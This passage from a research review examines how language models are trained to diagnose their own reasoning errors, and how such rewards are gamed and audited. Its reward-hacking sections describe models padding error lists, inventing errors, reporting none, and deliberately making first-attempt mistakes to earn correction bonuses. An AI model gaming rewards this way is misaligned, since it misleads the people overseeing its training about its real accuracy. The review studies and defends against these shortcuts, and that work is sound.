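| Its solution up to just before the named error | 31 | 0.07% |
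| The same, plus a replacement written without the reference solution | 47 | 0.17% |
| The same, plus a replacement written with the reference solution | 80 | 1.56% |

(The paper says there were 32 continuations per problem, but 29 solved problems would then mean at least 0.27% right answers. The percentages probably come from a larger sample.)

Deleting the named error and letting the model try again made almost no difference, and restarting the problem worked at least as well. Nearly all the benefit came from the content of the replacement step. Even without the final answer, that step can contain the main idea of the reference solution, much as a critique can reveal a method to a reviser. The results are therefore weak evidence of whether the model had found the right error. It may have found the error but been unable to think of a better step by itself, or it may have blamed the wrong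 step and still supplied a useful hint.

On these hard problems, the model's replacements were much weaker when it had no reference solution. They solved 47 problems, only seven more than starting over did, and produced about a ninth as many correct answers as replacements written with the reference.

Yang and colleagues also compared the replacements with hints taken from the start of the reference solution. Of 176 problems, the model solved 18 with replacements, 11 with hints, and 25 with both together. The comparison is unfair to hints because one criterion for choosing these problems was that 16 attempts with hints had failed.

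Yang and colleagues kept a replacement step for training only if at least one continuation from it reached the right answer, which left 1,076 problems. They fine-tuned the model on the steps before the error followed by the replacement, leaving out the rest of the successful solution, and then ran ordinary reinforcement learning with an answer checker. In a test on 235 problems, the fine-tuned model solved 202 at least once, compared with 111 when the training text included the rest of the solution. They suggest that copying whole solutions leaves the model with fewer alternatives to explore during reinforcement learning.

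| Training | Average on four test benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 25.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuning on full rewrites of failed solutions, then reinforcement learning | 28.7 |
| Fine-tuning on replacement steps, then reinforcement learning | 34.9 |

These averages exclude the training problems, which the published averages include. Excluding them reduces the gain over reinforcement learning alone from 5.5 points to 3.0. The comparison with full rewrites is a better test of targeted correction, because the model had the reference solution in both cases. Training on one short correction worked better than training on a complete new solution, perhaps because most of the text was still the model's own.

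The model is never rewarded for the diagnosis or trained to imitate it. On the duck problem, the model would learn to write 16 − 3 = 13 after reading the question, and the training text would not mention that multiplying was a mistake. The filter also accepts any replacement that leads to a right answer, even if the step it replaced was correct. If the training works, the model makes fewer of its old errors, but it gets no practice in finding the errors that remain.

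### Restarting just before the error

*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh et al., 2026) presents Self-Reset Policy Optimization, a method that does not need a reference solution. The model writes its solution as a series of separate steps. If the final answer is wrong, the model is told so and shown its steps with numbers. It must then name one step, which the instructions say should be the originating error, "not just the step where the failure ultimately becomes visible". It may not solve the problem again at this stage.

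The training procedure then keeps everything before the named step and samples four new continuations from there. An answer checker scores them, and GRPO compares them only with each other. Suppose the model correctly names "192 ≡ 1", and three of the four continuations reach 3. Those three get an advantage of +0.58 and the other gets −1.73. The update covers only the new text, so the substitution and the multiplication get no advantage. By default, the model also trains in the usual way on four attempts at each problem from the beginning.

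Naming a step that is too late does more harm than naming one that is too early. If the model restarts after "192 ≡ 1", all four continuations build on that false line. They will probably all fail, and a group with equal rewards provides no training signal. Restarting at the substitution gives the model more work to redo and makes the update less precise, but every continuation still has a fair chance of succeeding.

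Samanta and colleagues prove a theorem about the value of choosing where to restart. They call a point in a solution improvable if some next step would raise the expected reward by at least τ. Let p be the share of points the model visits that are improvable. A restart at a random point finds an improvable one with probability p, so the average gain it can count on is only pτ. The noise in each measurement stays the same. The number of samples needed to detect an effect grows with the inverse square of its size, so:

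- random restarts need a number of samples proportional to 1/(pτ)²
- restarts at improvable points need a number proportional to 1/τ²

If one point in ten can be improved, good targeting cuts the number of samples needed by a factor of 100. It also makes a larger update safe, because the update doesn't change the model's behaviour elsewhere. In this example, the guaranteed improvement from one update is about five times as large.

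The theorem assumes an oracle that always identifies which points are improvable, whereas the real method relies on the model's own guess. The analysis also assumes that next steps are sampled uniformly at random, but in practice the model generates them. This could matter a lot on hard problems. Even if a better step is possible from the point just before the error, restarting there is useless if the model almost never writes that step. That may be what happened when Yang and colleagues deleted the named error without replacing it.

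### Were the model's restarts better than random ones?

Samanta and colleagues trained two models, Qwen2.5-14B and OLMo-3-7B, on 400 olympiad problems and tested them on ten benchmarks in mathematics, science and commonsense reasoning. Restarting at the model's chosen step gave the best result on seven benchmarks for Qwen and six for OLMo. These are some of the accuracies, averaged over three training runs:

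| Model and benchmark | GRPO | Random restarts | Restarts at the named step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, olympiad problems | 25.0% | 25.7% | 25.5% |
| Qwen, materials science | 29.4% | 37.5% | 39.3% |
| Qwen, commonsense questions | 66.1% | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| OLMo, materials science | 51.3% | 37.9% | 55.9% |
| OLMo, commonsense questions | 72.3% | 56.9% | 74.8% |

In these results, the benefit of accurate diagnosis is modest and uneven. On the science and commonsense benchmarks shown, random restarts gave Qwen most of the gain over GRPO that restarting from the diagnosed step did. OLMo did much worse with random restarts than with GRPO on those benchmarks, although the random-restart results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 19 and 26 points. On new problems from the olympiad collection used for training, where the untrained Qwen model scored 26.0%, the diagnosed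 step had no advantage over a random one with either model.

The results were more encouraging in coding. On 383 programming problems, training with restarts at the named step reached a given success rate two to three times as fast as training with GRPO or random restarts. Training and final evaluation used the same problems with separate sets of software tests, so the result measures faster learning on problems the model had already seen.

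To check the diagnoses, Samanta and colleagues had a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, mark the step where each failed program went wrong. They called a restart clean if it came at or before that step. At least one of the four continuations succeeded after 28.7% of clean restarts, compared with 16.3% of restarts that left the error in place. This gap would be expected if avoiding the error helps, though the problems in the two groups may also have differed in difficulty.

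However, a model can restart cleanly without diagnosing the error accurately. If it always named the first step, every restart would be clean. Only about half of the restarts were clean, and random ones would do about as well if errors were spread evenly along the solution. Since the errors may not have been spread evenly, a fairer check would compare how often the model and a random choice name the exact step. It would also help to know how often four fresh attempts at the same problems succeed, since restarting before the error is only useful if it works better than starting again.

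The answer checker rewards only the continuations, not the choice of step. Samanta and colleagues leave training the model to locate errors more accurately to future work. The four continuations could provide a rough reward for this, since they measure whether restarting at the named step helps, but this would require comparison runs like those in the step-correction test.

### Putting a price on each kind of error

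Replacing a step or restarting before it requires locating only one mistake, but long tasks can contain several, some much more harmful than others. *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for agents, models that complete a task through a series of actions. Its main test is ALFWorld, a text-based game of household tasks such as cleaning or heating an object.

After each attempt, the agent is told whether it succeeded and lists its errors. Each entry must give a class of error from a fixed set, the step where the error occurred, and an exact quotation from that step. A program rejects the entry if the quotation doesn't match. The agent first learns to write these lists by imitating GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model.

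The list doesn't show how much each error matters, so Zhu and colleagues estimate this from the outcomes. They compare successful and failed attempts at the same task, which prevents the difficulty of the task from distorting the estimate. In the simplest case, there is one class of error and two attempts, A and B, of which exactly one succeeded. If x is the number of such errors per step, the method assumes that

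P(A was the success) = exp(βx_A) / (exp(βx_A) + exp(βx_B))

and finds the β that best fits many such comparisons. A negative β means that attempts with more of these errors tend to fail. The class with the most negative β gets a price of 1, and other negative classes get proportionally lower prices. Classes with a positive or zero β cost nothing.

Suppose searching the same cupboard twice has a penalty weight of 0.4, picking up the wrong object has a weight of 1, and an agent makes each mistake once in a 20-step attempt. Its total penalty is (0.4 + 1) / 20 = 0.07, before scaling by a factor that changes during training. The step with the wrong object receives 0.05 of this and the repeated search receives 0.02. Zhu and colleagues cap the total penalty so that errors can't make a successful attempt worth less than a failed one.

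The penalties let the agent learn from groups of attempts at the same task that all succeed or all fail. These groups made up 59–64% of the total in ALFWorld, and plain GRPO learns nothing from them. GRPO got a usable signal from 41% of all groups, and GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same situation in different attempts, got one from 72%. With the penalties, the share was 95%, though some of those signals may be wrong.

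To find out whether the penalties fell on the right steps, Zhu and colleagues had another language model, Qwen3.8-Max, read 300 failed attempts and mark the earliest step in each whose correction would most likely have led to success. They then ranked the steps of each attempt from largest penalty to smallest and scored the ranking as 1 divided by the position of the marked step, allowing an error of one step. A marked step in fourth place, for example, scores 0.25. The average score was 0.494 for their method, 0.303 for GiGPO and 0.266 for a random order. The largest penalty fell exactly on the marked step in 82 of the 300 attempts, compared with 21 for GiGPO.

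This is a clear improvement over GiGPO, but the answers came from a language model, and the agent had learned to diagnose errors from another one. If the two models use similar criteria for what counts as a mistake, agreement between the agent's diagnoses and the answers will overstate the agent's accuracy. The step-correction test could show whether the marked steps were decisive.

### What a matching quotation proves

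A matching quotation proves that the text exists, not that it is wrong. On the remainder problem, a diagnosis could wrongly blame a misreading of the question, cite the first step, accurately quote "n = 7k + 2", and still pass the check. When Zhu and colleagues applied the check to GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses, it rejected only 4.6% of the errors listed. The model usually quoted accurately, but the other 95.4% were not necessarily real mistakes.

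The penalties for each class of error partly protect against false diagnoses. If a class of alleged errors has nothing to do with failure, its penalty should fall towards zero. But training will still penalise a good step that is mistaken for an error in a heavily penalised class. The penalties also measure association with failure, so a symptom can receive a large penalty. For example, an agent that has misunderstood its task may search the same cupboards repeatedly, and training will then penalise the searching even though the misunderstanding caused the failure.

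The agent's diagnoses were fairly inaccurate about location. Before reinforcement learning, the agent placed the main error within two steps of GPT-5.6 Sol's choice 48% of the time, below the 60% minimum that Zhu and colleagues had set.

Even so, the agent learned the household tasks well. Starting from a 4-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on the diagnoses, training with the penalties reached 91.0% success on unseen ALFWorld tasks, compared with 80.6% for GiGPO. On short question-answering tasks of at most four steps, training with the penalties did slightly worse than GRPO and GiGPO from that starting point. Zhu and colleagues expect the method to help most on long tasks, where the final result is far from the step that caused it.

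### Why the diagnosis receives no reward

The same model acts and diagnoses its own errors, and each error it reports can lower the reward for its actions. If that reward also trained the diagnoses, the model could raise it by reporting fewer errors or choosing error classes with smaller penalties, without acting any better. Zhu and colleagues therefore exclude the diagnosis from the policy gradient, the part of the update that makes rewarded text more likely, so that the reward directly trains only the model's actions.

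This closes only the direct route, because the two roles share weights and learning to act can still change how the model diagnoses. Training also favours actions whose errors the model misses when diagnosing, since those errors aren't penalised. In a single training run, Zhu and colleagues found no general decline in the diagnoses. Of the broad error types that GPT-5.6 Sol reported, the model also reported 66% at first and 71% later.

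It is unclear whether the diagnoser needs to change during this training. Zhu and colleagues tried a version in which a frozen copy of the model wrote the diagnoses, and it succeeded on 82.8% of tasks. That is well below 91.0%, but this version also kept the scale of the penalties constant. The closest comparison, a version with a constant penalty scale and an evolving diagnoser, reached 79.1%. The 3.7-point difference is about five tasks out of 134, and the runs were not carefully matched, so neither version has a clear advantage.

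### From recognising an error to revising it

Some training methods concentrate on the place where the reasoning goes wrong without using a stated diagnosis. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes a solution, and a teacher model computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in it. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. In self-distillation, the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given the correct solution.

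Suppose the student has written "192 ≡" and gives 60% probability to 1 and 40% to 3, while the teacher gives 5% to 1 and 95% to 3. A common way to measure their disagreement is to sum q log(q/p), where q is the teacher's probability and p is the student's. Here the sum is about 0.70. It is close to zero at the substitution n = 7k + 2, where they agree. The training signal is therefore strongest at the false step, even though no one has labeled that step.

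But once the student has written the false step, the teacher must also show it how to recover. Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, found that a teacher can be bad at this even when given the correct solution. They gave a frozen teacher Qwen3-8B's wrong answers to competition problems. The teacher assigned an average probability of 94.5% to stopping at the end of a wrong answer, but only 22.0% to a reflective word such as "Wait" where the student had written one.

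Yin and colleagues describe this as part of a wider gap between recognising an error and revising it. They cite earlier work that found signs inside models that an answer was wrong, even when the models went on to give it. Their own probe shows that having the information needed to find a mistake isn't enough to make a model fix it. The teacher may not have recognised the error, though, since it may have made little use of the solution.

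To fix this, they update the teacher along with the student, so that anything the student learns about revising can improve the next round of teaching. With this change and a rearranged prompt, the teacher's probability of stopping after a wrong answer fell from 90.4% to 41.3% during training, and its probability of using the reflective words rose from 32.8% to 77.4%.

The full method raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy on four competition benchmarks to 66.0%, 35.6 points above self-distillation with a frozen teacher. With a limit of 8,000 tokens per answer, it beat a version of the frozen-teacher model given extra room to reason by 6.6 points. Yin and colleagues conclude from such comparisons that longer answers don't explain the whole gain. But they trained Qwen3-8B with its built-in reasoning mode switched off, so some of the improvement may come from recovering reasoning behavior the model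 already had.

A higher probability of "Wait" has the same weakness as a keyword count. The student learns to imitate whatever diagnosis the teacher writes after "Wait", whether it is accurate or false. The method may also work against diagnosis in another way. To keep answers short, the model rewrites its own solutions without detours or unnecessary reflection, then trains on the correct rewrites. This could remove the passages in which the model found and fixed a mistake.

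### A diagnoser that does earn a reward

*ReDiS* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) rewards diagnosis in a limited sense. The system answers questions about satellite and aerial images. Its Reasoner produces several candidate answers, each with a short description of the visual evidence. Its Diagnoser reads all the candidates, gives each a verdict, and picks the best one or rejects them all. Both use the same frozen model with separate sets of trainable weights.

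The Diagnoser can label a candidate as supported by the image, correct but with unreliable evidence, a hallucination, or impossible to assess. It is rewarded for matching target labels that a program derives from the reference answer. The target is "supported" if the candidate's answer is right, "hallucination" if it is wrong, and "impossible to assess" if the program can't read it. The reward is higher if the Diagnoser chooses a candidate with the right answer, or rejects the whole set when every answer is wrong.

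This avoids the conflict in Zhu and colleagues' method, because the Diagnoser loses reward if it hides an error by calling a wrong answer supported. The Reasoner can't benefit from a lenient Diagnoser either, since a wrong answer earns it no reward whatever the verdict. Among right answers, the Reasoner earns more for those the Diagnoser rates as credible.

The reference answer, however, contains no information about the evidence. Suppose a candidate correctly counts four aircraft but describes them as parked beside a terminal that isn't in the image. The accurate verdict, that the answer is right but the evidence is unreliable, earns the Diagnoser only partial credit, κ, a value between 0 and 1. The less accurate verdict, "supported", earns full credit. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the targets don't directly teach the Diagnoser to judge evidence or explain its verdicts.

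Liu and colleagues report that the whole system improved a 0.8-billion-parameter model by an average of 6.5 points on three benchmarks. But if κ is below 1, a Diagnoser that learned its targets perfectly would label every right answer as supported. All the Reasoner's right answers would then get the same credibility bonus, and the diagnoses would guide the Reasoner no better than an answer checker. To keep the diagnoses informative as the Diagnoser improves, its reward would have to include some check on the evidence, such as human labels for a sample of the images.

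## How rewards for diagnosis are gamed, and how to test them first

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving the outcome its designers wanted, or while making that outcome worse. This doesn't require intent. If a list of eight guesses gets a higher reward than a single accurate diagnosis, training makes lists of guesses more likely.

### Five shortcuts and their signs in the logs

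Some of these shortcuts have appeared in training, though mostly on related tasks. Others are predictions from how the rewards work.

| Shortcut | Sign in the logs | Observed or predicted? |
|---|---|---|
| Naming many possible errors | More errors named per diagnosis, and a smaller share of them real | Observed in a model explaining access decisions (described below); predicted for self-diagnosis |
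| Inventing errors in correct work | More correct traces rejected, and more right answers turned wrong by revision | Observed in critics rewarded mainly for fixing wrong answers |
| Reporting no errors | Fewer flawed traces rejected, and few wrong answers fixed | Observed in critics rewarded for right revisions, and as behavior collapse over two attempts |
| Giving specific but false detail | More claims per diagnosis, with accurate verdicts but causes that fail a hand check | DeepSeek saw this loophole in its verifier's reward; growth during training is only predicted |
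| Making easy mistakes in order to find them | Worse first attempts and larger gains between attempts | Observed with bonuses for improvement; predicted for diagnosis rewards |

Most of these signs are ambiguous without labelled work. The number of reported errors can fall because the model makes fewer mistakes or because it has stopped mentioning them. When each reported error lowers the model's reward, the model gets the most reward by reporting nothing, so Zhu and colleagues did not use that reward to train their agent's diagnoses.

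The logs also need to show the critic's verdicts on right and wrong solutions separately, because the verdicts can improve for one group and get worse for the other. This happened with the repair rewards that Xi and colleagues tried.

Cho and colleagues warned that rewarding the difference between two attempts could teach a model to spoil the first. The chart-coding model that wrote very poor first drafts did almost exactly that. *ReCrit* (2026) describes a method that gives the largest reward for correcting a wrong answer and a smaller one for keeping a right answer. This is reasonable for training the second answer, but if the same reward also trained the first, a mistake followed by a correction would receive a larger reward than two right answers.

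Abbasloo and Cheng train both answers together, and their reward values happen to remove most of the incentive to make a deliberate first mistake. Their model answers, argues against its answer, judges whether the opposing answer is right, and answers again. It earns 1 for a right first answer, 0.4 for a right judgment and 1 for a right final answer, or 2 for the final answer if the first and opposing answers were both wrong. Getting everything right therefore earns 1 + 0.4 + 1 = 2.4, the same as the best possible recovery from a wrong first answer, 2 + 0.4 = 2.4. A deliberate mistake gains nothing unless the model also tends to give up right answers, for which it loses another 0.5.

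### A task where a program knows the true reasons

In most training runs, nobody knows how accurate each explanation is, so a rising reward could mean that the explanations are improving or that the model has found a shortcut. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using a task where a program can compute the true reasons.

The task is to explain the decisions of an access policy, a list of rules that allows or blocks an AI agent's use of a tool. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role, the destination and whether the data contain personal information. These features have 124,416 possible combinations, few enough for a program to work out the decision for every one.

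A set of features is a sufficient reason for a decision if fixing those features guarantees the decision, whatever the other features are. The set is minimal if removing any one feature would lose the guarantee. Suppose a policy's only rule blocks interns from sending personal data to public websites. The minimal reason for a block is the user's role, the type of data and the destination. If the reason also included the user's previous violations, it would still be sufficient but not minimal.

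The model receives the policy, the request and the decision, and explains the decision in two to four sentences. A program picks out the features that the explanation cites. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the largest share of any one minimal reason that the explanation covers. The exact reward is

2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

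minus penalties for excessive length or stating the wrong decision. In one logged explanation, the model cited eight features, of which only three mattered. Precision was 3/8, recall was 1, and the score was 0.55.

### Training on flawed versions of the reward

Arunkumar and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, already fine-tuned on example explanations, for 150 steps with either the exact reward or one of seven flawed ones. The exact program scored every explanation in every run, but only the chosen reward affected training. The model's true score, which they call faithfulness, started at 0.731 on policies it had not trained on. Two runs with the exact reward raised it to 0.838 and 0.905, a mean of 0.871.

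One flawed reward checked only whether the cited features were sufficient. Adding superfluous features can't make a reason insufficient, so the model learned to cite more of them. In the first run, this reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in a second. The explanations got shorter in both runs, so checking for long answers would not have revealed the padding. A reward for recall alone had the same effect, ending at 0.974 with a true score of 0.692.

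An outcome-only reward scored each explanation on whether it stated the right decision. Because the prompt already contained the decision, nearly every explanation received the full reward, and 137 of the 150 steps gave no learning signal. The true score ended at 0.714, about where it had started.

Another version added noise by randomly changing whether each feature counted as cited. At a 5% rate, the true score still rose to 0.821. At 15%, about 80% of explanations had at least one feature miscounted, and two runs ended at 0.678 and 0.648. Arunkumar and colleagues say that noise "dilutes" learning, but both of these runs ended below their starting score. In an earlier setup with larger, unclipped updates, the score fell to 0.083 at the same noise level.

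In the last version, a language model, Claude Haiku, picked out the cited features. Training with this judge reached 0.865, about the same as with the exact reward. This was a single run, and the judge only had to identify which features the text mentioned, because the program still supplied the true reasons. The judges of proofs and reflections in earlier sections had the harder task of deciding whether an alleged error was real.

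### Auditing the reward before training

Arunkumar and colleagues also tested each reward without training a model on it. For 60 requests, they generated explanations from templates so that they knew which features each explanation cited. Some gave a full minimal reason and some gave half of one. Others cited every feature, cited only irrelevant ones, gave no reason, or stated the wrong decision.

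The audit then compared pairs of explanations with different true scores. Selection error is the share of pairs in which the flawed reward scores the worse explanation higher, with ties counting as half. A perfect ranking gives 0, and random choice gives 0.5. The outcome-only reward had a selection error of 0.504, about the same as random choice, because good and bad explanations usually state the same decision. The sufficiency reward had a selection error of 0.208. The audit also measured whether each reward was too high on average (optimistic) or too low.

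A later audit on the training policies gave slightly different figures:

| Training reward | Selection error | Average reward minus true score | Steps with a learning signal | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency only (two runs) | 0.209 | +0.185 | 55%, 66% | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 50% | 0.692 |
| Outcome only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 9% | 0.714 |
| 15% noise (two runs) | 0.192 | −0.060 | 100%, 100% | 0.678, 0.648 |
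| Language-model judge | 0.090 | −0.067 | 83% | 0.865 |
| Policy with one rule missing (two runs) | 0.066 | −0.083 | 89%, 97% | 0.875, 0.840 |

The reward based on an outdated policy did little harm, although many of its scores were too high or too low. GRPO-style training depends mostly on how attempts rank against each other, and this reward usually ranked them correctly.

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted a formula in which damage, the loss of true score compared with exact training, is proportional to selection error times the share of steps with a learning signal. Optimistic rewards did 2.3 times as much damage per unit of this product, so the researchers recommend a reward that errs low over one that errs high. The table suggests a weaker conclusion, since the 15% noise had almost the same selection error as the recall reward but did slightly more total damage because it affected every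 step.

Whether a judge scores too high or too low can also depend on the text used to test it. The judge scored the template explanations too low on average, but at the start of training it gave the model's own explanations 0.884 when their true score was 0.731. An audit should therefore include text from the model that will be trained.

### What the experiment leaves open

Arunkumar and colleagues fitted the formula after the first set of runs, so the real test was a second implementation with two model families. The sufficiency reward did some damage in all ten comparisons, and in seven the effect was more than twice its standard error. But the damage was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 originally. For one run, the formula predicted 0.311 and the actual damage was 0.084. They tested several explanations, such as numerical precision and the number of trainable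 parameters, and none accounted for the gap. The audit is better at detecting a weakness in a reward than at predicting how much harm it will cause.

The padding habit carried over to five real public policies. On these, the model trained on sufficiency had the highest combined score of six models, 0.779, because citing nearly everything raised its recall to 0.965. Its precision was 0.702, close to the lowest of the six. A single combined score can hide padding, so the logs should show precision and recall separately.

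The experiment also did not test self-diagnosis, because the model explained the decisions of a policy it was shown and never had to find a mistake of its own. A program can list every true reason for an access decision, but not for a bad plan or a misread question. The models also had 4 billion parameters or fewer, and stronger ones may find other shortcuts.

### Partial matches and loose matches

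When no program can compute the truth, a reward can use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model checks one by one. For the remainder problem, one criterion might be "names the step that turns 192 into 1 and says that the remainder should be 3". In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions with rubric rewards.

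GPT-4o-mini judged the criteria during training, and a panel of three stronger models checked its judgements. Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of GPT-4o-mini's newly credited criteria that all three panel models rejected. This share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

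The wrongly credited criteria fell into three groups:

- In 36.0% of cases, the answer met only part of the criterion. A diagnosis that names the false step but omits the correct remainder could earn credit this way.
- In 34.6%, the judge credited something the answer had left unsaid. "Check the division" does not say what is wrong with it.
- In 29.4%, the judge matched too loosely, often by accepting the right topic in place of the right claim. "There is a problem with the modular arithmetic" would fit almost any error in that solution.

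Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in nearly the same proportions, but GPT-4o-mini made them about seven times as often. A better judge may therefore make fewer of these mistakes without eliminating any one kind.

A better judge also can't fix a rubric that leaves something out. In the medical run with the stronger judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and under 9% went to checking correctness or penalising unwanted content. During training, the answers grew longer and contained more factual claims, including more false ones.

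Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain with more balanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the false claims. The imbalance is still a good reason to expect specific but false details from a model trained on a diagnosis reward that only lists points to mention, because adding a claim can raise the model's score and never lowers it, even if the claim is false.

### Why the training logs are not enough

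*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that a monitor using only the training logs cannot tell whether all the diagnoses a checker accepts are true. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, meaning rewards from automatic checks.) Imagine two worlds with the same model and the same checker. In the first, every diagnosis the checker accepts is true, and in the second, some are false. The checker gives the same rewards in both, so training makes the same updates, the model writes the same text, and the logs are identical.

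For the same reason, no correction based only on the logs is guaranteed to reduce accepted errors while preserving correct responses. The same logs could arise whether the responses it suppresses are errors or correct.

This rules out a general guarantee, but some monitors can still be useful because outside knowledge can exclude some of the possible worlds. For example, if we know that each training trace contains exactly one inserted error, a diagnosis that names eight must be mostly wrong. The signs in the table of shortcuts are informative only when combined with this kind of knowledge or with some labelled work.

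Moya and colleagues' remedy is to audit some accepted responses for true correctness. Their correction makes the errors found in this way less likely, but first removes any part of the update that would change how fast the acceptance rate is growing. If acceptance keeps its pace while accepted errors become rarer, correct responses must become more common. (The argument assumes that the checker never rejects a correct response.)

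They tested this on a half-billion-parameter model that had to replace digits according to given rules. The checker covered only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which those two were right and the rest were wrong. With ordinary GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers raised the share of correct answers to 95.2%, and auditing all of them raised it to 97.2%. However, the task was designed to be hacked, and a program can audit digits without mistakes, while experts checking diagnoses of long proofs will be slower and sometimes wrong.

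A leaky reward doesn't always do much damage. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or a separate, larger set (about 105 per task). Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per task and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. This count predicted on which tasks failing programs would earn reward during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. About 48% of the failing programs that earned reward had confirmed bugs. After 400 steps, the model trained on the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher on new tasks than the one trained on the original tests.

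The share of wrongly rewarded programs did not grow during Zhang's training either. This may be because different wrong programs passed each weak set of tests, so the model could not learn one trick that worked on every problem. Padding does work on every problem. A diagnosis reward is probably closer to the padding case, because listing many errors or reporting none would also work on every problem.

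### An audit for a diagnosis reward

These findings suggest the following test:

1. Collect traces with known errors, preferably the model's own mistakes with human labels, and an equal number of correct traces.
2. Write several diagnoses of each trace. For a flawed trace, include an accurate diagnosis, the right step with a false cause, a later symptom, an accurate diagnosis among invented errors, and a claim that nothing is wrong. For a correct trace, include an acceptance and a detailed invented error. Add some diagnoses by the model itself.
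3. Have people score the diagnoses for accuracy without seeing the reward. Calculate the selection error and the average gap, both overall and for each shortcut.
4. Train briefly, count the groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, and watch for the signs in the table of shortcuts.
5. During the full run, have experts check a random sample of accepted diagnoses and a smaller sample of rejected ones. If accuracy falls while the reward rises, stop and add the new shortcut to step 2.

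Here is step 3 for the duck problem, with invented accuracy scores and a reward of 1 for naming the right step:

| Diagnosis | Accuracy | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| "The first line should subtract three, not multiply by three" | 1.0 | 1 |
| "The first line is wrong because the ducks lay 13 eggs" | 0.5 | 1 |
| The accurate diagnosis plus seven invented errors | 0.3 | 1 |
| "The solution is correct" | 0 | 0 |

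The four diagnoses make six pairs. The reward ranks the three pairs that include the last diagnosis correctly and ties on the other three, so the selection error is 1.5/6, or 0.25. The average reward is 0.75 and the average accuracy is 0.45, so the reward overstates accuracy by 0.30. The breakdown is more useful than either total because it shows that the reward can't detect a false cause or a padded list.

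Deliberate mistakes need a separate check because the model games the reward in its first attempt, not in its diagnosis. If a wrong first attempt followed by a perfect diagnosis and repair earns more in total than a right first attempt, the designer should not use that total to reward the first attempt's tokens.

The sample in step 5 can be fairly small if the aim is only to notice a common problem. If 10% of accepted diagnoses are false, checking 29 at random will find at least one false diagnosis about 95% of the time. If only 2% are false, it takes 149 checks to have the same chance of finding one.

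## One mistake scored under each reward

The remainder problem is short enough to score by hand. The first attempt has four lines of working, and only the last, 192 ≡ 1 (mod 7), is false. The right answer is 3. Suppose the model then receives an instruction to look for an error and answer again, and writes these six invented responses:

- A names the false line, explains that 7 × 27 is 189, and answers 3.
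- B writes "wait, let me re-check", names no error, and answers 3.
- C blames the substitution n = 7k + 2, which was sound, then starts again and answers 3.
- D gives the same diagnosis as A, but slips when subtracting 189 from 192 and answers 4.
- E calls all four lines suspect, starts again, and answers 3.
- F declares the work correct and answers 1.

### The scores

The scores depend on these assumptions:

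- Final answer: 1 for answering 3, otherwise 0.
- Progress bonus: r₂ + 2(r₂ − r₁), where r₁ is 0 because the first attempt was wrong.
- Verdict only: 1 for stating that the first attempt is wrong. B never states this, so it gets 0. (A grader that treated a changed answer as a verdict would give it 1.)
- Location match: 1 for naming the fourth line. The version with a penalty divides this by the number of lines named.
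- Checked critique: 1 if the verdict is right and every named error is real, 0.5 if only some are real, and otherwise 0. The checker makes no mistakes.
- Repair over baseline: a separate reviser sees the first attempt and the diagnosis, but not the new answer. It succeeds 60% of the time when it knows only that the attempt is wrong. With a diagnosis, it succeeds 90% of the time for A and D, 60% for B and C, 70% for E and 20% for F. The score is the difference from 60%.

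| Response | Final answer | Progress bonus | Verdict only | Location, no penalty | Location, with penalty | Checked critique | Repair over baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right diagnosis, right answer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.30 |
| B: empty check, right answer | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C: false diagnosis, right answer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D: right diagnosis, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | +0.30 |
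| E: every line suspect, right answer | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | +0.10 |
| F: no error found, wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.40 |

Suppose the six responses form one GRPO group and the reward depends only on the final answer. Four answers are right, so the mean reward is 0.667 and the population standard deviation is √(0.667 × 0.333), or 0.471. A, B, C and E each get (1 − 0.667) / 0.471, which is about +0.71. D and F each get (0 − 0.667) / 0.471, or about −1.41. Training therefore reinforces the false diagnosis in C and discourages the accurate one in D.

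The progress bonus triples every reward here, which also triples the mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Rewarding only the verdict raises D's advantage to +0.71, but C also gets +0.71.

Location match is the first of these rewards to separate C from D. Without a penalty, A, D and E all get an advantage of +1.00, so calling every line suspect scores as well as finding the error. With the penalty, A and D get +1.39 and E gets −0.28. The checked critique's half credit leaves E at +0.19, so in this group that reward would slightly encourage a list of three false complaints and one true one.

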